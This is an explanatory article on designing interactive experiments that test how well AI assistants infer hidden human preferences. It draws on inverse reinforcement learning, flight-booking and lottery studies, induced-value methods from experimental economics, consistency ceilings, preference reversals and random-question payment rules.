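# Designing interactive experiments that measure how well AI infers hidden human preferences

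## What the experiments measure and why a correct choice is not enough

Preference inference means working out what a person values from what they say and do. Booking assistants, shopping agents and household robots all need some version of it, because people seldom spell out everything they care about. Researchers study it with interactive experiments in which a person, or a program playing one, has a preference and an AI system receives some evidence of it over several exchanges. The researchers then check what the system has learned, which is the hard part.

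Suppose a traveller looks at three flights and writes, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The assistant books the correct flight but still cannot tell why the traveller wanted it. JetBlue may be the traveller's favourite airline, or it may have had the lowest fare that day or the only departure after work, in which case the airline's name was just the shortest way to identify the flight. The reason will matter if JetBlue flies only at dawn next month. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses this request to introduce a flight-booking game in which one player's words have to guide the other's later choices.

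### Preferences as weights

The traveller's hidden preference is what the traveller values among the options, which the assistant does not see. To calculate with it, researchers write it as a reward function, a rule that scores each option for a given person. The usual rule is a weighted sum. Describe an option by a list of numbers φ, one for each feature, and the person by a list of weights θ, one for how much each feature counts. Then multiply and add:

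r = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

The person prefers the option with the highest r, and a negative weight marks a feature the person dislikes.

Suppose only two features matter, whether the airline is JetBlue (1 or 0) and how late the flight leaves (from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest). Flight A is a JetBlue evening flight with φ = (1, 0.9), and flight B is a Delta morning flight with φ = (0, 0.2). For a traveller with θ = (0.5, −0.5), who likes JetBlue and dislikes late departures, A scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05 and B scores −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10. The table adds two other travellers and a later choice between flights C, with φ = (1, 0.1), and D, with φ = (0, 0.9).

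| Traveller | θ | A: JetBlue, evening | B: Delta, morning | C: JetBlue, dawn | D: Delta, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline loyalist | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Late riser | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Early riser who likes JetBlue | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

Offered A and B, all three travellers take A, and all three could ask for it in the same words. Offered C and D, the late riser switches to Delta. The loyalist and the early riser still agree, and it would take something like two JetBlue flights at different hours to part them. (A preference is identifiable when the available evidence can tell it apart from every rival.)

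For the late riser, the word "JetBlue" is a surface cue, meaning a feature of the wording, the options or the person that predicts the right answer in the test but isn't what the person values. Price is probably the most common surface cue. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. If the cheapest flight is usually the right answer, a model that makes this assumption scores well for every traveller.

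Recovery means inferring the hidden preference well enough to predict choices when surface cues no longer point to the answer. A and B alone are not enough to demonstrate it.

### Four achievements behind one score

An accuracy figure can measure how well an AI carries out a request, predicts the next similar choice, predicts choices in changed situations, or states the preference weights. Only predicting choices in changed situations counts as recovering the hidden preferences.

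An assistant can carry out some requests without knowing anything about the person. "The JetBlue flight", for example, picks out one flight, and any competent reader can find it. With a looser request, the assistant can do what was asked and still choose badly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) calls an action correct if it meets the explicit request, and preferred if it also suits the person's unstated wishes. By these definitions, the traveller's flight was correct but not preferred.

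An assistant can often predict a person's next similar choice from what people generally choose. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a language model to estimate trade-offs such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They used the estimates to predict each person's choices in seven survey datasets before seeing any of them. Accuracy rose by 5 to 40 percentage points over a starting point that assumed nothing about tastes. On most of the datasets, describing only the task, with no details about the person, raised accuracy almost as much. This is useful to a company with new customers, but it means that an experimenter can't treat high accuracy as proof that the AI has learned about an individual.

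Ellis and Huang's own experiment shows why such a figure is hard to interpret. Their 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then chose from 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the old choices and 71% from the written instructions, so people conveyed their preferences somewhat better by choosing than by describing. But most of the new pairs were slight alterations of the old ones, and Claude needed only two of the old choices to predict as well as it did from the written instructions. Two choices cannot reveal much about a person's attitude to risk, so a fair part of the 74% may come from knowing how most people choose between lotteries.

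Predicting players' choices is harder in new situations. In Lin and colleagues' study, the component that interpreted requests picked the flight a player was describing 74% of the time. The researchers then used the weights that their full system had inferred to predict choices from 1,000 new sets of three flights, without any new requests from the players. These predictions were 59.1% accurate, which shows that the system had recovered the players' preferences only in part. Guessing would have scored 33%, and a system that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five would have scored 60.2%.

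Models that predict human behaviour more broadly show a similar gap. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models on records of people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. On new participants in those experiments, the prediction errors (average negative log-likelihood) of eight models differed by at most 0.028. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the spread was 0.244. To test critics' suspicion that such models merely continue the pattern of past answers, Oh and Gobet blanked out the content of the tasks and the feedback. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training, so they were evidently using the content, but it took a deliberate manipulation to find that out.

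An experimenter can ask a model directly for the weights it infers, but these may not match its choices. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models, after five rounds of flight choices, questions such as how much the user cares about price on a scale of 1 to 5. They then calculated which flights the stated weights would favour. Qwen 2.5, a small 2024 model they had trained for the task, picked the right flight 68% of the time when asked directly, but its stated weights led to the right flight only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. Gemma 2, without special training, showed the opposite pattern, with its direct choices right 37% of the time and its stated weights leading to the right flight 48% of the time. Human participants who played the assistant were also inconsistent, and their picks agreed with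 their own stated estimates only 42% of the time.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, also trained simple decoders to read estimates of the user's preferences from the internal activity of some of these models. In a model trained on the correct answers, the decoded estimates held more information than the model's recommendations used, so a wrong recommendation does not prove that the information was missing. The researchers also point out that different beliefs about a user can lead to the same recommendation. A correct recommendation is therefore weak evidence of a correct belief.

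### The parts of an experiment and how each can fail

Every experiment of this kind has the same six parts. One of them is the true preference, which is either an assigned preference or an own preference. The experimenter gives the participant an assigned preference and pays them to pursue it. An own preference is one the participant already had, so the experimenter has to measure it.

| Part | In the flight example | What can invalidate it |
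|---|---|---|
| Person | A paid participant, or a simulated user (a program that plays the traveller from a private description) | The participant clicks through carelessly; the simulated user recites its description |
| True preference | The weights θ | The participant ignores the assigned weights; a questionnaire mismeasures the participant's own |
| Means of communication | Messages, or past choices | A message gives the answer away, or carries too little for anyone to infer it |
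| Options | The flights on offer | The best flight is always the cheapest |
| AI | The booking assistant | It saw the test items in training, or guesses from typical tastes |
| Score | The share of new flight sets it gets right | Lucky or generic answers count as success; only easy cases enter the count |

*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of language-model tests, uses the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The review traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed it for things like personality that nobody can check directly. Hidden preferences are similarly hard to check directly, and two narrower questions help in judging an experiment that tries to measure how well AI infers them.

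Internal validity is the extent to which an experiment supports its claim about cause and effect. Here, the claim is that the AI predicted well because it learned this person's preference from the evidence. Any other explanation for the score weakens that claim. Ellis and Huang addressed one such explanation by not telling participants that their final choices would be used to grade the AI. Participants who knew might have made choices to match their own written instructions.

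External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, options and settings. Lin and colleagues tested their system on the 91 highest-scoring of 813 games, those in which the two players had communicated best, so their result of 59.1% may well be too high for ordinary players.

The two kinds of validity can conflict. Qiu and colleagues built 624 equally common simulated users, one for every combination of five possible weights on four features, except the user who cares about nothing. Some of these travellers like long, expensive flights with many stops. Knowledge of typical tastes is useless for predicting what such a population wants, which is good for internal validity. The untrained Gemma 2 was right only 37% of the time after five rounds, while an ideal observer, a calculation that updates on the evidence by Bayes' rule, reached 81%. Qiu and colleagues then recruited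 500 real people as users. With them, the untrained models did well after a single round but did not improve with further evidence, which the researchers attributed to people's predictable preferences, such as for low fares. Testing only real people and measuring only accuracy could have led the researchers to mistake good guessing for learning, and testing only simulated users would not have shown how well guessing works with actual travellers.

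### From watching behaviour to assisting a person

The question is older than language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that maximises a reward its designers have specified. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem of finding the reward function that a given optimal behaviour maximises. They found that a large set of reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. To choose among them, they picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives most clearly. This choice is a convention, because the behaviour contains no further evidence about which reward function is correct.

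*Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) expresses the reward as a weighted sum of known features, θ·φ. It addresses tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to say exactly how they trade one aim against another. The program learned the task by watching an expert.

In both papers the person being watched simply acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows θ at the start, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

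Suppose θ is 0.49, so that two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each item is worth 1.00. A human acting alone makes two staples. A robot that takes this choice at face value infers that θ is below one half, estimates it as 0.25, the average of the possible values, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by choosing the pair they like slightly less. Because the meaning of a choice depends on the person's purpose, an experimenter has to know whether participants were choosing for themselves or teaching.

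Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulated navigation task and scored the robot's estimate in three ways: the reward lost by acting on it, the mismatch between the paths it predicted and the true ones, and the numerical distance between the estimated and true rewards. Demonstrations meant to teach the robot scored better than plain expert demonstrations on all three measures. But the measures correlated only weakly, even though the experimenters knew the true rewards exactly.

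### What conversation changed

A robot watching someone make staples has only that person's actions as evidence. A sentence can give an order and a reason at the same time, and listeners cannot always tell the two apart. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user says they like "the cheap jetblue flight". The user may be fond of JetBlue, or may only be saying which cheap flight to book.

Language models also start with assumptions about people's preferences. In the earlier experiments, the researchers specified what the program assumed before it saw any evidence, often that all weights were equally likely. Nobody specifies these assumptions for a language model, so the experimenter has to measure how well it would do without any information about the person.

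Who asks the questions also matters. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants can discover preferences rather than follow ones they are given. The assistant asks a user with hidden preferences one question per turn and offers a complete answer after each reply, and a judge decides whether that answer satisfies every preference. Success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. The assistants were small models from around 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the difficulties of the design still apply.

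In one of their conversations, the hidden preference is an aversion to spicy food and the task is to recommend restaurants in Mumbai. The assistant's third question is about dietary restrictions, and the user replies that they avoid spicy food entirely. A real assistant should ask this, but the reply leaves nothing to infer. Another assistant might spend four turns asking about regional cuisines and have less evidence to infer from, so comparing the two mixes skill at asking with skill at inferring. The game also ends at the first success, which gives the assistant up to ten attempts at a personalised answer, and one could pass because the restaurants happen to serve mild food. The same language model, GPT-4o, played both the user and the judge. Tsaknakis and colleagues checked the judge's reliability separately, but a success still depends on the simulated user and the judge behaving as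 intended, as well as on the assistant being tested.

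## Establishing what the participant prefers

The experimenter has to know what the participant prefers to judge whether an AI's prediction is right. An experimenter who assigns the preference already knows it, but has to get the participant to act on it, which is hard. Participants act on their own preferences without encouragement, but the experimenter has to work out what those are from their answers to other questions, and people don't always answer the same question the same way.

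### Paying people to want something

Economists assign preferences to participants to study markets. To check whether a market delivers goods to the buyers who value them most, a researcher has to know what the goods are worth to each buyer. The researcher therefore invents a token with no value of its own, privately tells one buyer that it is worth $5, and promises to pay that buyer the difference between $5 and the price they negotiate. A buyer who gets the token for $3.20 earns $1.80, and a seller with an assigned cost of $2 earns $1.20 from the same trade. Economists call the $5 an induced value, and Vernon Smith set out the theory behind it in *Experimental economics* (1976).

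The same promise works with flights. Suppose the features are how late a flight leaves and how much legroom it has, each from 0 to 1, and the experimenter pays M = θ·φ dollars with θ = (4, 2). The participant need not care about late flights or legroom. They only have to prefer more money to less, a condition that Smith called nonsatiation. If u(M) is the satisfaction they get from M dollars and u′ is the rate at which it rises, then the rate at which they will trade one feature for the other is

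u′(M)θ₁ ÷ u′(M)θ₂ = θ₁/θ₂ = 2.

Healy shows in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes on Smith's theory, that the unknown u′ cancels. One participant may badly need the money and another may hardly notice it, but both will give up two units of legroom to avoid one unit of lateness.

The cancellation depends on participants knowing what each option will pay. A participant who isn't sure how an assistant will read a message is choosing between gambles, so the shape of u matters again, because a cautious person may word the message differently from a bold one. Some economists try to avoid this problem by paying participants in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in dollars. *Incentives*, a handbook chapter by Cox and Sadiraj on paying participants, reports that tests of whether this works have given conflicting results.

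Smith's other conditions, which he credited to the economist Louis Wilde, concern the payment. Saliency requires the payment to depend on what participants do, in a way they know and understand. A flat fee for turning up is not salient, and in practice a bonus is not salient either if participants clicked past the screen that showed its formula.

Dominance requires the payment to outweigh whatever else participants care about, mainly effort and boredom. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, paid traders a commission of 5 cents a trade on top of their profits to compensate for the effort of trading. He conceded that an experimenter can never be certain of having paid enough. The experimenter sets the payment for an action, but participants weigh that payment against the effort involved, which nobody observes.

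Privacy means that participants know only their own payments, since people who can see what others earn may start competing with them or trying to equalize earnings. Cox and Sadiraj describe a severe test in which every buyer had the same value and every seller the same cost, with more units on one side of the market, so in theory the scarcer side should take the whole gain. Markets still worked efficiently when traders knew only their own values or costs and received small commissions, but prices approached the predicted level more slowly when everyone's values and costs were public. In a cooperative game like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues', where both players receive the human's reward, participants have less reason to envy each other, and the experimenter's main concern is to hide θ from the player who is supposed to infer it.

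People act on assigned values when these conditions hold. In laboratory markets that use stock exchange trading rules, traders capture close to 100% of the possible gains within a few rounds, which they could not do if many of them disregarded their assigned values.

Critics often call assigned values artificial. Smith replied that financial markets are full of such values, because a share in Chrysler is worth something to its holder only as a claim on the company's earnings and assets. This is a good defence of market experiments, but it is weaker for experiments on inferring hidden preferences. A traveller's dislike of dawn flights is not a claim on anything, and the traveller may never have put it into words, whereas a participant with θ on a card can read it out.

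Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, a 2026 critique of the field's rules, objects that participants arrive with their own motives and that payment adds to these without replacing them. A participant who hates dawn flights and is paid to choose as if they loved them has both preferences. Gneezy also doubts that paying people always makes them try harder. In an experiment he ran with Aldo Rustichini, people paid a small amount for answering IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing. Camerer and Hogarth's 1999 review of 74 studies, which Cox and Sadiraj summarise, found that incentives improved average performance in 22 studies, made no difference in 28 and worsened it in 9. Smith himself thought that asking people to imagine their profits instead of paying them could be informative, though he expected the results to vary more with the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of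 the task.

### Participants who lose hold of the assigned preference

Bored participants can leave records that look like preferences. In an experiment by Cox and Grether, people sold bets in an auction where a clock showed a falling price, and their selling price was set by when they dropped out. One bet had a top prize of $16 and an average payout of $3.85. The clock started at $16 and fell by 5 cents a second, so it took just over four minutes to reach $3.85. Many of the people playing for imaginary money got tired of watching and left early, so they were recorded as valuing the bet highly, while people playing for real money stayed. The experiment didn't assign participants a value for the bet, but a participant who is bored enough will also ignore assigned weights. An AI that learns from those records will learn about the participant's impatience instead of the weights.

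Misunderstanding of the rules is harder to fix. Cason and Plott gave people a card that they could exchange for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. A price was then drawn at random, and anyone who had asked for that amount or less sold the card at the drawn price. The best answer is $2, but 111 of the 244 participants gave answers suggesting that they expected to receive the price they asked for, as in an ordinary sale. People asked for more money when the maximum possible random price was higher. A researcher who did not know that the card was worth $2 would have concluded that participants valued it more highly. Cox and Sadiraj do not expect larger payments to help, because people who have misread the rules believe they understand them. Practice is more promising. Plott and Zeiler trained participants thoroughly in a similar procedure and found no gap between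 buying and selling prices, although 27 of 39 earlier experiments had reported one.

Participants can also forget the preferences they were given. Lin and colleagues' flight game has eight weights, more than most people can remember, so a designer should keep the weights on the screen throughout.

These lapses can make the AI's score too low or too high, depending on what the experimenter scores it against. Suppose that 20 of 100 participants ignore their assigned weights, and that an AI correctly infers what every participant wants. If the experimenter scores its predictions against the flight that the assigned weights favor in each set of three, the AI will be right for the 80 participants who follow their weights and, by luck, about a third of the time for the other 20. It will score about 87%, losing 13 points because of the participants' lapses. If the experimenter instead scores the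 AI against participants' own later choices, the score can be too high. Participants who have gone back to wanting low fares are easy to predict, so an AI that assumes everyone wants the cheapest flight will get credit for predicting their choices.

The obvious precaution is to have participants make a few paid choices before they interact with the AI. Someone with the weights (0.5, −0.5) for JetBlue and lateness should choose a dawn JetBlue flight over an evening one, and someone who doesn't is not applying the weight on lateness. The experimenter should decide in advance how many such mistakes disqualify a participant. Otherwise, the experimenter may be tempted to exclude participants whose preferences the AI inferred poorly.

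### Measuring a preference the participant already has

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, with its 13 choices, written prompt and 13 new choices, avoids all of this by using people's own attitudes to risk. In each half, two of the 13 pairs had a plainly better lottery, five were hard, with no obvious rule to apply, and six tested for a well-known inconsistency. Many people choose a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but many of them switch to the larger prize when the choice is between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between risks, they should not switch, because both chances have only been divided by four.

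After the first 13 choices, participants had to spend at least a minute on the screen where they wrote a prompt instructing the AI. They could look back at their choices, but Ellis and Huang gave no sample prompts because participants might copy them. Participants also chose which of two agents should act for them, one that would see their past choices or one that would see their prompt.

Each participant received a $5 fee plus the outcome of one lottery, drawn at random from four sets of 13 decisions (a common way to give participants a reason to take every decision seriously). One set held the participant's own new choices. The others held the decisions made for them by the agent with the choices, the agent with the prompt, and whichever agent they had picked. A careless prompt could therefore lower a participant's earnings. Participants earned an average of $12 for 27 minutes.

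Experimental economists forbid lying to participants, mostly because their method depends on promises about payment, which people who have been lied to may stop believing. Gneezy cites a study in which people who learned that an experimenter had deceived them were less likely to return, and many who returned behaved differently. But economists generally don't count withholding the purpose of a question as deception, so Ellis and Huang could use the new choices to grade the agents without telling participants.

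Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang dropped 23 who had pasted text into their prompts, since an AI might have written it, and six whose prompts gave no information (two were blank, and one read "select A"). The remaining 267 gave these results with Claude Opus 4.5:

| Evidence about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
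| The participant's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 old choices | 73% |
| All 13 old choices | 74% |
| All 13 old choices, used by a standard risk model instead of Claude | 75% |

The no-information baseline, Claude's accuracy when guessing a stranger's preferences, matters most for interpreting the other results. Seeing all 13 past choices raised accuracy nine points above this baseline, and seeing the prompt raised it six. The easy pairs inflate both scores, because Claude got 99% of them right with past choices and 95% with prompts. Without those pairs, accuracy falls to about 70% with past choices and 66% with prompts.

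Two predictors can be equally accurate and still make different predictions about the same people. The risk model describes each person with little more than a number for how much they dislike risk. It did as well as Claude, within the margin of error, but the two disagreed on one choice in five. Each pair had only two lotteries, so one prediction had to be right whenever they disagreed. Since their total scores were almost equal, each must have been right in about half of these cases.

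Two choices were enough to match a prompt only when they came from the hard pairs or from the pairs that test for inconsistency. Nearly everyone chooses alike on the easy pairs, so an AI can learn little about a participant from those choices. An experimenter who reports how many choices an AI needed should also report which ones.

Ellis and Huang attribute the prompts' lower score to people's difficulty in describing what they want. When Claude received a participant's 13 choices and the same instructions, it wrote a prompt that predicted the new choices better than the participant's own prompt did. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People used "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude, which favoured "expected" and "value". A written prompt can evidently convey most of the information in the choices, although this doesn't prove that the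 participants could have written such a prompt. Models also differ in how well they summarise choices. GPT-5.4 scored 71% with prompts it had written itself and 74% with Claude's. Ellis and Huang also found that the two agents' scores were closer for people whose prompts resembled Claude's, but this resemblance accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

Past choices predicted better than the prompt for 46% of participants, the prompt predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. For participants who never showed the inconsistency, the two methods predicted about equally well. Each additional instance in the first half (up to four were possible) was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the prompt's score and 2.6 points in the score from past choices. People with more complicated attitudes to risk may find those attitudes harder to put into words.

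If an experimenter gives an AI both a participant's prompt and their choices, the AI's score will depend partly on which source its developers trained it to favor. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

Participants were poor judges of which agent served them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not distinguishable from chance. Yet 82% chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Their expectations were wrong, even though they earned 25 cents for each accurate estimate. Those who chose the prompt agent believed, on average, that it did better than the choice agent, but it did worse.

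### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the other agents on Slack, with no chance for its owner to step in. The employees exchanged the actual goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

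Anthropic secretly ran the market three more times. In two of the four runs, a coin toss decided whether each person's agent used Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

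The owners then looked at the results of all four runs and rated them. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

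This evidence is limited. With 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with no preference for Opus and also with a fairly strong one. Only 52 of the 69 participants completed the whole survey. The deals in the mixed runs never took place, although participants did not know that when they rated them. An average of 4 on the fairness scale can come from deals that were all fair or from a mix of deals that favored one side or the other. Still, the prices differed measurably and the fairness ratings did not, even with the alternatives laid out side by side.

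Project Deal measured bargaining, which an agent can do badly while understanding its owner perfectly, so its evidence about preference inference is indirect, but still fairly strong. If people don't notice that they got about 40% less for a bicycle, they are unlikely to notice that an assistant has misjudged how much they care about legroom, especially when they never see the flight it should have found. A high rating can show that a participant found the result acceptable, but people find many results acceptable even when the assistant has got their preferences wrong. Ellis and Huang's participants could not tell which agent knew them better even when money depended on it.

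Held-out choices are better evidence, but an experimenter using them still has to decide whether the test is about what participants like or what they would buy at the time. One Anthropic employee's Claude agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase matched his taste exactly, which staff found uncanny, but he probably would not have bought a second one that week.

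### How predictable a person can be

Suppose a traveller slightly prefers flight A to flight B and picks A 80% of the time. The best possible predictor always predicts A, so it is right 80% of the time. This accuracy is the consistency ceiling for that question, and knowing more about the traveller can't raise it.

The experimenter can't see the 80% directly but can ask the question twice. The two answers match if the traveller says A both times or B both times, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A predictor can still be right 80% of the time. It is easy to mistake the 68% repeat rate for the ceiling on accuracy, which makes an AI look closer to perfect than it is.

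If every question were equally difficult, the experimenter could work back from a repeat rate a to the ceiling with the formula

ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2,

which turns 0.68 into 0.80. Real questions vary. Imagine that the traveller never wavers on half of them and has only a 60% favourite on the other half. The ceiling is again 80%, the average of 100% and 60%. But the repeat rate is now 76%, the average of 100% and 52%, and the formula gives 86%. For choices between two options, the true ceiling lies somewhere from the repeat rate up to the formula's figure, and asking each question more than twice narrows the range.

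All of this assumes the traveller answers afresh each time. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which makes them look more predictable than they are, so experimenters should space repeated questions well apart and ask other questions in between. But if too much time passes, the traveller's tastes may actually change.

Ellis and Huang changed every pair between the two halves of their experiment, even if only by raising the stakes. Their data therefore contain no exact repeats, and the ceiling is unknown, which makes Claude's 74% hard to interpret. If the ceiling is 78%, Claude gained nine of the 13 percentage points available above the no-information baseline, or about 70% of the possible improvement. If it is 90%, Claude gained nine of 25, or 36%. Repeating a few lotteries would have made the ceiling much easier to estimate.

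Assigning preferences to participants avoids part of the problem, because the correct answer under θ is fixed. A participant's lapses can still produce misleading evidence about θ, but they don't affect the answers used for scoring.

### Preferences that form during questioning

A ceiling of 80% assumes that the traveller has a preference and expresses it unreliably. Some psychologists doubt that the preference is there until someone asks. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. As Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts, gamblers there chose between two bets like these:

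- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24
- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5

Gamblers were offered two bets, a safer one and a long shot, each worth nine chips on average. They chose the safer bet about half the time. When they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. In related experiments, some people kept choosing the safer bet while pricing the long shot higher, and Lichtenstein and Slovic repeatedly took money from them by trading at their stated prices.

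Slovic argues that the two questions prompt different kinds of thinking. People naming a price start from the amount they could win and usually adjust it down too little, while people choosing give more weight to the odds. When he and his colleagues later replaced the money with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, which are harder to use as a starting point for a price, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The psychologists John Payne and James Bettman similarly argued that shoppers pick a way of deciding to suit the task and form their preferences as they go. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) also challenge the assumption that people know their own tastes, citing research in which irrelevant cues changed what people would pay for ordinary products.

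If this is right, the participant may have no real preference for the experimenter to find. An AI that learned the gamblers' values from their prices would predict their choices badly, even though it had made no mistake.

Economists first tried to eliminate the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work and corrected for them, but still found reversals, slightly more of them with real money than without. Cox and Grether later eliminated the effect, but only in markets where people traded for real money over five rounds. In the same experiment, repetition and real money didn't eliminate it among people who named their prices outside a market. People can therefore become consistent under pressure, but few get repeated practice with penalties when they book a flight, and the result doesn't show that they had a consistent preference beforehand.

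A more recent reply is that unreliable answers can look like a preference reversal. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that people may make errors at different rates when choosing and when pricing. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the safer of two lotteries, but they express this preference 90% of the time when choosing and 60% when pricing. The safer lottery will look far more popular in the choices, though nobody's preference has changed. The paper's loosest test requires only that each person be more likely than not to favour the same lottery under both methods.

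O'Donoghue and colleagues applied such tests to 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In 70–80% of them, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when pricing, as the psychologists had said. But the results of 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

Even the casino results could pass the loosest test if every gambler slightly preferred the long shot, chose almost at random and expressed the preference more reliably through prices. Group totals can't rule that out. But that explanation doesn't fit the people Lichtenstein and Slovic kept taking money from, since someone who reverses every time isn't answering at random.

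Stable preferences fared much worse in a stricter test, which links each person's choices to the prices the same person gave. O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data, though their test assumes bell-shaped distributions of tastes and errors, and the rejections could be due to that assumption. The difference between the two methods also lost its familiar direction, with choices making people look more cautious in about half of the groups and prices doing so in the other half. On this evidence, a preference measured by one method doesn't transfer cleanly to another, but the claim that people have no preferences until asked goes too far.

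An experimenter should therefore measure the true preference in the form in which the AI will have to use it. If the AI is going to choose flights, the answer key should consist of choices between flights. However, this makes it harder to compare kinds of evidence fairly. Ellis and Huang tested both agents on choices, so one agent had already seen the kind of answer it had to predict, while the other had to predict choices from a description. Some of the three-point gap may come from that mismatch rather than from participants' failure to find the right words. The order of the tasks might have helped the agent that used descriptions, since people who have just written down a rule may then follow it, even without knowing that anyone will compare the two.

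People's choices are not always a better guide to what they want than what they say they want. Ellis and Huang mention people who give in to the moment or who want to make a good impression. If someone asks an assistant for healthy meals but keeps ordering dessert, the request and the orders suggest different preferences, and the experimenter must specify beforehand which one counts.

Conversation can change the preferences the AI is supposed to infer, a difficulty that lotteries on a screen don't have. An assistant that asks a traveller about layovers may lead them to care about layovers, and then predict their next choice very well. To check for this, the experimenter can have participants choose among some flights before the conversation and among comparable ones afterwards, while a second group makes both sets of choices with no conversation in between. If only the first group's choices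 shift, the assistant has influenced their preferences, or at least helped them work out what they prefer.

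## Paying participants so that truthful choices serve them

Comparing someone's choices before and after a conversation can show that their preferences changed, but only if they picked what they wanted both times. Economists try to ensure this through how they pay participants. A payment rule is incentive compatible if participants do best by answering truthfully, whatever their preferences are. Whether a rule has this property depends partly on how people treat risk, and a rule that has it in theory can still fail with people who misunderstand it.

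### Why paying for every choice can distort all of them

An Ohio State University overview of work by two of its economists illustrates the problem with shoes. Participants choose between an apple and a left shoe, then between a banana and a right shoe. A single shoe is useless, so nearly everyone prefers the fruit both times. But if the experimenter hands over everything they pick, participants do better to misstate both preferences and pick the shoes, because they leave with a pair.

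Something similar could easily happen in an experiment on preference inference. Suppose participants choose between restaurants ten times and receive a voucher for each one they pick. Someone who would pick Thai food on any given evening might still spread the ten vouchers over several cuisines for variety. An AI that learned from these choices would infer that the person has no favourite.

The usual remedy is to pay for only one question and to pick it at random. If a coin toss decides which question counts, nobody can end up with a pair of shoes:

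| Answers | Heads: question 1 counts | Tails: question 2 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, banana (the truth) | Apple | Banana |
| Apple, right shoe | Apple | Right shoe |
| Left shoe, right shoe | Left shoe | Right shoe |

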